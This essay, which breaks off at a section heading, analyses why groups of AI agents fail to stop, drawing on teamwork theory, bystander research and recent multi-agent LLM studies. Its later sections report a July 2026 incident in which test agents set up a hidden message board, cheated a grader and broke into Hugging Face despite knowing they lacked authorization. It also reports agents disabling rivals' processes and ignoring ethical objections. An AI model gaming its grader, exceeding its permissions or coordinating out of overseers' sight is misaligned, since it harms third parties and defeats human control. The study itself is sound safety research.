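The duty to tell teammates matters in practice. Milind Tambe discovered this with teams of simulated helicopters in military exercises in 1995 and 1996, and his paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists some of the failures. A company of helicopters ran out of ammunition and failed to infer that its mission could not continue. A commander broke off an attack and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. In another exercise, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

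Tambe had first given these agents coordination plans written for particular situations. He replaced the plans with STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules based on joint intentions. Under these rules, agents communicate to establish and end their commitments, and they weigh whether each message is worth sending. The duty to tell would have covered the commander but not the scout, because a crashed helicopter can't send messages, so STEAM also has the team monitor its members and reassign their roles. According to Stone, STEAM solved these problems in general. However, the missions all had an end, and the largest team had sixteen pilots.

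### Rules for reconsidering

In a 1993 paper on coordination, Nicholas Jennings separated commitments from conventions, which the joint persistent goal combines. A *commitment* is a pledge to do something, and a *convention* is a rule for when to reconsider the pledge and what to do then. Under a simple convention, an agent must drop its commitment if the goal is achieved, the goal is unattainable, or the motive for it has gone. A *social convention* covers how the agent treats its team-mates. For example, it may require an agent to inform the others whenever its commitment changes.

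Cohen and Levesque fix these rules in their definition, whereas Jennings leaves them to the designer, who can therefore add reasons that have nothing to do with success. For example, the company could give its server agents a convention that if the server's response time doubles, an agent must suspend its requests, tell every other agent to do the same, and not resume until an engineer says so. An agent following this convention could suspend its requests without first persuading anyone.

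Conventions can also be too loose. If the agents reconsider after every small setback, they will spend their time renegotiating and finish little.

### One hundred reports, or as many as possible

Suppose five agents have the joint persistent goal "finish 100 reports" because a client has asked for them. This goal can end in any of the three ways. It is achieved when one agent files the hundredth report, and that agent then has to tell the other four. It becomes impossible if someone deletes the source data after 60 reports, and irrelevant if the client cancels the order.

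The definition needs a result that is false now and could become true, and the goal "produce as many reports as possible" doesn't clearly supply one. The result could be that the group has produced as many reports as it ever can, but this can't be true while the group can still produce another. It could instead be one more report than the group has so far. The agents then achieve their goal every time they file a report, and immediately have the next one as their goal. On either reading, achieving the goal never lets the agents stop while they can still produce another report. This is an inference from the definition, whose original examples are tasks that end. Later versions of the theory also cover goals of keeping something true, such as keeping a server running, and they let agents give these up only on the grounds that they are impossible or irrelevant.

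An operator who types "as many as possible" wants the agents to do something. On a strict reading, though, the goal is impossible because nobody can ever achieve it, so the agents may drop it immediately. That reading would also mean they could not have adopted the goal in the first place.

Real jobs have deadlines, so an open-ended goal need not be endless. Levesque and colleagues anticipate this in a footnote, where they allow the condition $q$ to include an expiry date. If the goal is "as many reports as possible by five o'clock on Friday", then $q$ becomes false at five o'clock, and the team may stop however many reports it has produced. But the operator has to supply the date, since an open-ended goal doesn't include one. A deadline also doesn't release the team early if its work causes harm. If the agents' queries overload the client's database on Wednesday, the agents are still committed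 until Friday.

A budget could also serve as the condition, but it is harder to use. Every agent with a clock can tell when it is five o'clock and can assume that the others can too, but it may not be able to see the group's total spending, just as the server agents could not see the total load.

"Finish 100 reports" also doesn't let the agents stop because they are causing harm. If the database becomes overloaded after 60 reports, the job is unfinished, the agents can still finish it, and the client still wants it done. An agent that notices the overload has no grounds for giving up the goal unless the designer has put the limit into $q$, for instance as "the client needs the reports and the database is coping". Under the 1991 definition, any agent that sees the database failing must then tell the others. The weak goal in the 1990 definition doesn't cover irrelevance, so an agent that privately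 learned that $q$ was false would have to keep working towards $p$ until the whole team mutually believed that $q$ was false.

Even then, leaving the commitment only ends the agents' obligations to each other. Each agent may still be prompted to write reports and can keep doing so by itself. If the company wants the work to end, it has to use a convention to tell the agents what to do once the commitment is over.

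### Why stopping at the same moment is so hard

Under the definition, a commitment ends when the agents reach a mutual belief, and Levesque and colleagues assume that they always can. In the 1980s, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used a puzzle called the *coordinated-attack problem* to show why this is a strong assumption. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

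The same difficulty arises with stopping. Suppose agent A runs a pump that fills a tank and agent B runs a pump that empties it equally fast. If only one stops, the tank overflows or runs dry. A learns that the water is contaminated and messages B, "Contaminated. Stop at noon."

| Messages that have arrived | What the agents know |
|---|---|
| None | A knows about the contamination. |
| A's message | B knows, but A doesn't know that B knows. |
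| B's acknowledgement | A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that its reply arrived. |
| A's acknowledgement of that | B knows that A knows that B knows, but A can't be sure of this. |

If A stops at noon after sending only the original message, and that message was lost, B will keep pumping and the tank will run dry. So A waits for B's reply. But B knows that A will stop only if the reply arrives, so B waits for A to confirm it, and A then has the same worry about the confirmation. Each message adds another level of "A knows that B knows", but its sender still can't tell whether it arrived.

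*Common knowledge* is the same endless chain as mutual belief, with knowledge in place of belief. If $E$ stands for "everyone knows that", the fact $\varphi$ is common knowledge when

$$E\varphi \ \wedge\ EE\varphi\ \wedge\ EEE\varphi\ \wedge \ldots$$

No finite number of messages is enough for the two agents to coordinate a stop if each message might be lost. To see why, suppose some procedure always made the agents stop together or not at all. Take the case in which they stop after the fewest delivered messages, say four. The sender of the fourth can't tell whether it arrived, so that agent stops either way. Since the agents always stop together, the other must also stop without the fourth message. Three messages would then have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that four was the fewest. The same argument rules out three, two and one, so the agents must stop at noon even if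 no messages are delivered, whether or not the water is contaminated.

The agents can't be certain of success here, but they can make failure unlikely. If one message in ten goes missing, independently of the others, A can send three copies and stop at noon regardless. The probability that B misses all three is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. Halpern and Moses also defined weaker kinds of common knowledge that agents can reach if their messages are sure to arrive but may be late. In one kind, all the agents learn the fact within some fixed interval of each other. If B can be at most ten seconds behind A, the operator needs only a tank with ten seconds of slack.

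Most groups of agents don't need to stop together. The server recovers as its agents quit, whatever their order, and an email agent that stops a minute before the rest does no damage. In such cases the company can use a simpler rule, where each agent stops when it receives the order to stop, without waiting to find out whether the others have received it.

This rule reverses the default of the joint persistent goal. If a message is lost, one agent keeps working and the others stop, whereas in a team that waited for mutual belief, all the agents might keep working. However, a single mistaken agent can halt the group needlessly. An operator who finds that risk too great could require a vote, which would add messages and delay.

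### Finishing and agreeing in current systems

Language-model agents often get into trouble well before questions of common knowledge arise, because they fail to notice that a task is over. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Agents that were unaware of the conditions for ending made up 12.4% of the failures, and agents that repeated steps they had already completed made up another 15.7%. Stopping too early accounted for 6.2%. (These are evidently shares of all failures rather than of runs, since the 14 figures add up to about 100%.)

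On these figures, agents miss the end of a task twice as often as they stop before it. The tasks did have an end, so under the terms of the joint persistent goal, the agents could have dropped the goal as achieved but failed to do so. A clearer finishing condition would help. These counts don't measure how often agents have goals with no end point.

The counts may not apply to every kind of group either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failures in those systems, such as step repetition, depend on a shared process and don't arise in the same form when each agent has its own context. Early stopping occurs in both settings. For instance, an agent with its own context may submit its result while it is still waiting for another agent's answer.

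The theory also does not address what happens when an agent fulfills its duty to tell the others that the work should end, but they don't believe it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies ignored corrections as one cause of failure in groups of LLM agents, along with premature consensus.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* offers a remedy for premature consensus. In its main example, three agents work on a problem whose correct answer is 13, and their first answers are 17, 17 and 13. A system that accepted this first majority would return 17. After the agents read one another's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13, so the majority is now correct. Under the paper's rule, an agreement is therefore stable only if enough agents give the same answer for several rounds in a row. If the majority changes, the count starts again.

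The researchers tested how long an agreement should last before the group accepts it, using three models and a set of school maths problems. The group was right 85% of the time after one round of agreement and about 98% of the time after two. A third or fourth round only made it slower. In another test, with five models and olympiad problems, accuracy was close to zero when one answer was enough and about 43% when three models had to agree. Requiring four or all five brought no improvement. So a majority that lasted for two rounds did as well as unanimity, at least on questions with one correct answer.

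In this system, a leader collects and counts the agents' answers. Once an agreement has lasted long enough, the software cancels any agents that are still working. This stops the whole group and avoids the regress of acknowledgements, because only the leader has to establish that the agents agree.

The guarantees assume that an agent that reads the others' answers will do at least as well as the best of them. The paper supports this with an experiment in which a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, rose from 43% to 79% on a test of general knowledge after it saw the reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, whose own score hardly changed. But in Anthropic's experiment where each of four agents held a different decisive fact, most groups settled on the worse option, and waiting another round might only have confirmed their mistake.

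An operator could instead ask such a group, after every batch of reports, whether it should stop. Nobody has shown that the method works for this question. Copies of one model may agree on the wrong answer no matter how many rounds the operator runs. The paper also assumes that an agent fails only by going silent, as when its server crashes, and otherwise follows the protocol. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that receives the group's decision to stop but keeps writing reports.

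## Why no member takes on the task of stopping the others

A group can vote on whether to stop only after one of its members raises the question. Suppose the company gives each of its twenty server agents a button that pauses all of them, and lets every agent look up the server's load. Every agent can then detect the overload and end it. All twenty might still fail to press the button, because each leaves it to the others or takes the others' activity as a sign that nothing is wrong.

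### People who leave it to someone else

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students, each alone in a room, talked over an intercom about the personal problems of college life. Each student heard another participant who seemed to have a seizure and asked for help, but the voice was a recording. The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

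| Other listeners | Students who went for help before the seizure ended | Average time before they went |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students could not see or hear how the other listeners reacted, so they were not copying anyone. Those who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many were trembling when the experimenter came in, and they asked whether the victim was all right.

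The table gives the chance that one particular student helps, which is not the victim's chance of getting help. If five listeners each fail to act 69% of the time, and decide independently, all five fail in $0.69^5$, or about 16%, of cases. Two listeners both fail in $0.38^2$, or about 14%, and a single listener fails in 15%. On these figures the victim is about equally safe with one listener or five. (The groups of students were small, with 13 to 26 in each condition, so the near-match may be partly luck.)

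In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average ($g = -0.35$). The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when an attacker was present, and when the helper risked physical harm. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing. Fischer and Tobias Greitemeyer later reported that people who expected helping to go badly for them were more willing to help when a passive bystander was present.

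One explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency quickly, and another is that they count on bystanders for physical support. Only the first has an obvious parallel among agents on a server. An agent doesn't become braver because nineteen others are present, but it might react faster to a message that the server is about to fail than to a slow rise in response times.

Some logicians use the same term to mean that more than one party is to blame for an outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute it. If both do, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. The twenty server agents are in the same position once they have the button, since any of them could then prevent the overload alone. But this definition doesn't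 predict whether any of them will press it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann made a prediction in 1985 using a game called the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose there are $N$ agents, and each gains $b$ if the group stops. Any of them can stop the group by pressing a button, but an agent that presses it loses $c$, which is less than $b$. An agent that presses therefore gets $b - c$ whatever the others do. An agent that waits gets $b$ if someone else presses and nothing if nobody does.

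If everyone else is sure to wait, an agent should press, and if anyone else is sure to press, it should wait. The game therefore has $N$ stable outcomes in which exactly one agent presses, but identical agents that can't communicate have no way to settle which one. They can all follow the same rule only if it leaves the choice partly to chance. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent waits. The rule is an equilibrium if pressing and waiting are equally good for each agent:

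$$b - c = b\,\big(1 - q^{N-1}\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-1}}.$$

Nobody presses if all $N$ agents wait, which has probability

$$q^N = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{N}{N-1}}.$$

If pressing costs a fifth of what stopping is worth, so that $c/b = 0.2$, the equilibrium looks like this:

| Agents | Chance that a given agent presses | Chance that nobody presses |
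|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

A single agent would always press, since $b$ is more than $c$. As the group grows, the chance that nobody presses rises towards 20% but never reaches it. Most of the increase comes from the first few additional agents, so a group of 100 is hardly worse than a group of 20.

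Experiments support only half of this prediction. According to the summary in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), people volunteer less often in larger groups, but experiments typically don't find that larger groups end up with no volunteer more often. That agrees with the calculation from Darley and Latané's figures, in which five listeners were about as likely as one to leave the victim without help.

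#### If the agents share the cost

In Diekmann's game, the volunteer takes a loss and everyone else benefits without one. Agents with a common payoff share every loss, so they seem to have no reason to wait for each other to volunteer.

This is correct if extra presses do no harm. Suppose a pause loses the group jobs worth $c$, however many agents press. The group gets $b - c$ if anyone presses and nothing otherwise, so pressing can only help, and a well-designed group of any size will always stop.

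But suppose every press costs the group $c$, for instance because each one sends an engineer to investigate. If the agents can't communicate and all follow the same rule, the group's expected payoff is

$$b\,\big(1 - q^N\big) - c\,N\,(1 - q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q^{N-1} = c/b$, the same condition as in Diekmann's game. Twenty agents with exactly the same goal will therefore still fail to stop 18.4% of the time, even if they follow the best shared rule available to them. They accept this risk to avoid sending twenty engineers. The problem disappears if someone decides in advance which agent should press.

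So in theory, the company can remove the dilemma by building a button that works once and ignores further presses. If the agents still don't press it, something other than the common payoff must be affecting their choices.

#### What could still hold an agent back

Operators often give a group one goal but score each agent by how many jobs it completes. An agent that pauses the group leaves its own job unfinished, which lowers its score. Training can also discourage an agent from pausing the group if developers reward each agent for its contribution to a shared task. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) predicts that such training will encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, but the public information it reviews covers only the training of models as subagents.

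Training may also make members less likely to stop the others. Developers train models to finish what they are asked to do, and a model that has learned to work under a coordinator may have learned to leave decisions about the whole group to the coordinator. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that models deferred to other agents in the July 2026 attack partly because they had been trained as subagents.

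Often the instructions never mention stopping. An agent told to "write the login page" has no instruction to watch the server, and its developers may have trained it, with good reason, not to act outside its task. In Diekmann's game, such an agent would count as one that waits, but it has not weighed any costs, so lowering $c$ would not change its behaviour.

Language-model agents can stop each other when their own task requires it. Anthropic had three copies of one model each translate the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. In some runs, they disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes. In other runs, some of them backed down and refused to escalate. These agents had conflicting goals, so the experiment doesn't show what agents with one shared goal would do. It does suggest that when an agent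 is reluctant to stop the others, the reason need not be a general reluctance to interfere.

### Taking the others' activity as evidence

*Conformity* is the tendency to match one's choices to those of others. It can keep a group going even if every agent would be willing to stop it, because an agent that sees the others working may conclude that the work is fine.

This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose an agent sees slow responses and thinks it 70% likely that the server is overloaded. It assumes that each of the other nineteen would have noticed an overload and pressed the button with a probability of 20%, independently of the rest. Nobody has pressed. If the server were overloaded, the chance of this would be only $0.8^{19}$, or about 1.4%, so by Bayes' rule the agent should now believe that

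$$P(\text{overload} \mid \text{nobody pressed}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8^{19}}{0.7 \times 0.8^{19} + 0.3} \approx 3\%.$$

The agent drops its suspicion and goes on working. But if the other agents never looked at the load, their silence is not evidence about it, and the agent's suspicion should have stayed at 70%. If they are copies that would all have noticed an overload or all have missed it, their silence counts as only one observation, and the suspicion should have fallen only to about 65%. The agent has misjudged what the others know, and each of the nineteen others may be misjudging what this agent knows in the same way.

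A group can also fail to use information that only one member has. This happened to most groups in an Anthropic experiment in which each of four agents held a different decisive fact. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, in which members either never mention what only they know or don't press the point once a consensus has formed. An agent that has noticed an overload could make either mistake.

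Training agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously would have a drawback, because a model that believed every warning would be easy to halt with a false one. In another of the company's experiments, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

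#### Following the majority when nothing is at stake

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) measured how strongly language models follow a majority. The researchers gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' current opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no instruction to agree and no reason to prefer either option.

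If $N_+$ agents hold one opinion and $N_-$ hold the other, let $m = (N_+ - N_-)/N$. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big].$$

The researchers call $\beta$ the majority force. At $\beta = 0$, an agent ignores the others and chooses at random. When the group is split 60 to 40, an agent joins the larger side about 60% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and about 80% of the time if $\beta$ is 3.5.

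In most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, and beyond a certain size the group practically never reached full agreement. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. These models are all old, but the more capable among them could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

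*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests that being in a large group does not protect an agent from the pull of the majority. It attributes the limit on that pull to models' difficulty in making out a narrow majority in a long list. When three quarters of a group took one side, the models followed it at every group size. A group in which nearly everyone is still working has a much clearer majority than that.

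De Marzo also told ScienceAlert that the results show only "a basic ingredient" of coordination. The agents had no facts to weigh, whereas an agent that considers stopping usually has some reason of its own. A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), covers this case. It adds a term $h$ for the agent's own preference:

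$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh\big(\beta(m + h)\big) + 1\big].$$

Let the first opinion be "stop", with $\beta = 2$ and a preference for stopping of $h = 0.2$. An agent in an evenly divided group then chooses to stop 69% of the time, but only 4% of the time if all the others want to continue. In a large group that starts out working, about 94% of the agents end up wanting to continue at any moment, even though each of them leans towards stopping. If $h$ were above about 0.27, most of the group would eventually choose to stop.

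The experiments covered nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly on political and social questions. The theoretical model predicted that a group could become stuck in the position its members leaned against for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30% with ChatGPT. Simulations of 20 pairs for each language model agreed well with the predicted boundary. But groups of Gemma agents that started in favour of fossil fuels always returned to renewable energy, so their preference for it was strong enough to overcome the initial majority.

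The researchers also gave a group of 50 agents 35 new members that never changed their minds. The group's opinion changed, and it stayed changed after the researchers removed the 35. An operator might be able to use this effect to stop a group, since a few persistent objectors might start a shift that continues without them. The researchers didn't ask the agents about stopping, so applying the result to a running group is an extrapolation.

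#### When the right answer is obvious

Agents don't always follow a majority. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated Solomon Asch's experiment with three language models. In the experiment, several actors give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines, and people go along with the group in about a third of their answers. When the prompt described an ordinary group task, none of the models ever did. When the prompt said the task was a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer 83.3% of the time, while the two Llama models hardly changed.

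This suggests that an agent that can clearly see 1,200 requests against a limit of 1,000 might not be swayed by nineteen others. The risk of being swayed is greater when the sign of trouble is ambiguous or the limit is a matter of judgement. The same evidence also casts doubt on any experiment that a model could recognise from its training data, because the model may produce the result it has read about.

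### Teams that behave worse than their members

An objecting agent also needs the others to listen. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to a single model and to an organisation of agents running on that model. In ten of them, a client asked a consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based these on conduct for which American regulators had faulted companies, such as a bank raising its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two were software tasks in which profit conflicted with safety: recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

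With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Another model graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 by Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and those from single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Single agents refused more of the jobs, and refusals earned high marks for ethics, but the difference was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters judged 74 proposals without knowing where they came from and also preferred those from single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

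In the transcripts, some agents sent emails about their ethical concerns, but colleagues with narrower tasks ignored them and later left them out of the correspondence. When some agents refused to take part, the rest wrote the proposal without them. Withdrawing from such a group does not stop it, and may remove the member most likely to object again. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a ranking that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking, but approved this one without comment.

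The result varies a lot between models. With Opus 4.5, the organisations' ethics penalty shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly vanished on the sepsis task, but it was as large as before on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organisation, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics, and the researchers chose the tasks because they set profit against ethics. The study therefore shows that a group can behave worse than its members, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

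#### Looking for diffusion of responsibility

To find out why, some of the same researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders on both software tasks (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning AI Teams*). In the sepsis task, the agents had to write a program that decides which patients to treat, at \$4,000 per treatment and \$500 per discharge. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most \$1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% already brings the average to \$1,445.

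Teams tended to put saving money ahead of patients. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught a 59-percentage-point smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a team either safer or more dangerous.

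The researchers used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents that could have done so. Coders tended to keep to their own part of the program even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone.

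In a regression on all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The difference was 18 points among runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the program, 17 once the researchers also accounted for whether anyone noticed the harm, and 4 once they added whether anyone tried to fix it. So the main problem in teams was failing to act on the harm after someone noticed it. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program restored most of the missing behaviour.

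Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that diffusion of responsibility accounts for much of the gap on this task. The evidence is weaker on the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The regression also can't prove causation, because teams that tried to fix the program may have differed from other teams in ways nobody recorded. The model that annotated the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it marked.

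The coders also differed from the single agent in more than number, because each coder had only one part of the task. A coder who ignores a missed sepsis case may expect a colleague to deal with it, as Darley and Latané's students did, or may simply be following an instruction to write one module. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether the problem grows with the size of the group, because every team had nine members.

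### Direct tests of the bystander effect

Several papers resemble the original bystander experiment more in name than in design. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeats the experiment with language-model agents meant to imitate people. Given Bose's results, it would be hard to tell whether such agents were reacting to the other listeners or repeating a famous finding.

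In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that other AI systems had checked a problem and agreed on an answer. The answer was wrong. With two checkers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, fell from 100% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also affected, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the wrong answer. The checkers existed only in the prompt, and the model's task was to answer a question, so nobody needed its help. The paper treats diffusion of responsibility and conformity as inseparable, although Darley and Latané had separated them by hiding participants from each other.

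In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models played the volunteer's dilemma in groups of three to ten. The models lied about what they would do in 35 to 41% of cases, with no trend as the groups grew. This rate does not measure the chance that nobody volunteers, which is what Diekmann's formula predicts.

There appears to be no sound direct test so far, though one could be quite simple. The experimenter would give an agent the server's load, a button and the same instructions every time, and vary only how many other agents it believed had a button. Diffusion of responsibility should make the agent press less often with nineteen others than alone, even if it can't see what they are doing. With conformity, it should press less often only when it can see that they have carried on.

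## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and many recognised that they had no permission. The agents shared a message board, so any of them could have objected in front of the rest. A few objected to particular steps, but the group never decided to stop.

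Two investigations came out on 26 August 2026. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. OpenAI conducted the other investigation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes many of the agents' messages, and a longer technical report from OpenAI gives the timeline.

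### How separate runs became a group

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep each isolated from the others. Some had a large enough budget to run for days.

Many of the tasks had no solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

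The agents rarely gave up when a task was impossible. Many looked for a way to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a service from which they all downloaded software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They exploited weaknesses in several pieces of software to reach each other, the internet and finally Hugging Face.

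Agents had used the same service as a message board before. In May, an agent in training left a note there asking for a missing file, and others found it and added their own. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

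Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's staff, unlike the agents, had the authority to end the whole run. The responders on 27 June knew about the board and let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the crash eight days later did not know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating.

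#### A goal that nobody assigned

OpenAI gave each agent its own task, but the agents with impossible tasks all needed a general way to make the automatic grader pass them. Within hours of finding each other, they had adopted this as a shared goal and were working on it together, although each also kept an interest in its own score.

Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, and they could have submitted it for full marks because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had found it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the grader would check. Some kept working for days after they had the flag.

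The agents therefore mutually believed that they had not achieved their joint goal, and nothing on the board could correct that belief. If OpenAI had told them how the grader worked, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would also have learned that cheating was rewarded.

### From one breakthrough to hundreds of attackers

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the large-budget agent.

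The attack grew out of this research. Agents thought that Hugging Face might hold records of other runs of the test, which could reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data.

About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack at that point. After another agent confirmed the discovery, hundreds dropped their other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, some only briefly. In all, about 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

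Much of this sharp rise could have occurred even if no agent cared what the others were doing, although it looks like conformity. The discovery had also changed what an agent could gain by joining. Until then, an agent that wanted a private dataset usually had to request access and wait. Now hundreds of agents, nearly all copies of one model with the same aim, had the same new opportunity within a few hours, so many could have joined independently.

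Wijk and colleagues used a language model to look for the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts. All 100 agents had joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that the group could use | 66 |
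| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents, or returning a favour | 21 |

The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that most agents joined because they hoped to find something that would help them pass the test, and that relatively few joined because another agent told them to. But an agent can be influenced by others without mentioning it, and many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

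These agents knew where the limit was, so a lack of information does not explain why they went ahead. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents on the overloaded server, by contrast, could not see the group's total.

### What HOLD, VETO and STOP could stop

The agents developed their own ways of stopping each other. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, or STOP. Some agents also counted as the owner of a shared file or project. About 3,800 messages dealt with coordination, which included assignments and go-aheads as well as holds and vetoes.

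These devices often worked when a pause helped the group's plans. Many agents called the group the "swarm". The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers asked the swarm to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, and others waited for its go-ahead. In another case, a file that a team needed had disappeared, and its owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed this. The owner later thanked the teammate.

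The group also learned from one mistake. An agent volunteered for an experiment that might crash its own run, and then failed to report back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everybody not to repeat the test, and the group became much more cautious about experiments that could crash their own runs.

At other times, agents ignored holds. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that others were blocking a queue with constant updates and had "ignored our pause requests". Anyone could post under any name, so holds could also be faked. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted as another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, partly so that others could tell who had issued a HOLD, GO or VETO. At least 19 agents sent a total of 429 signed messages that day, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

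#### An email and a 40-second deadline

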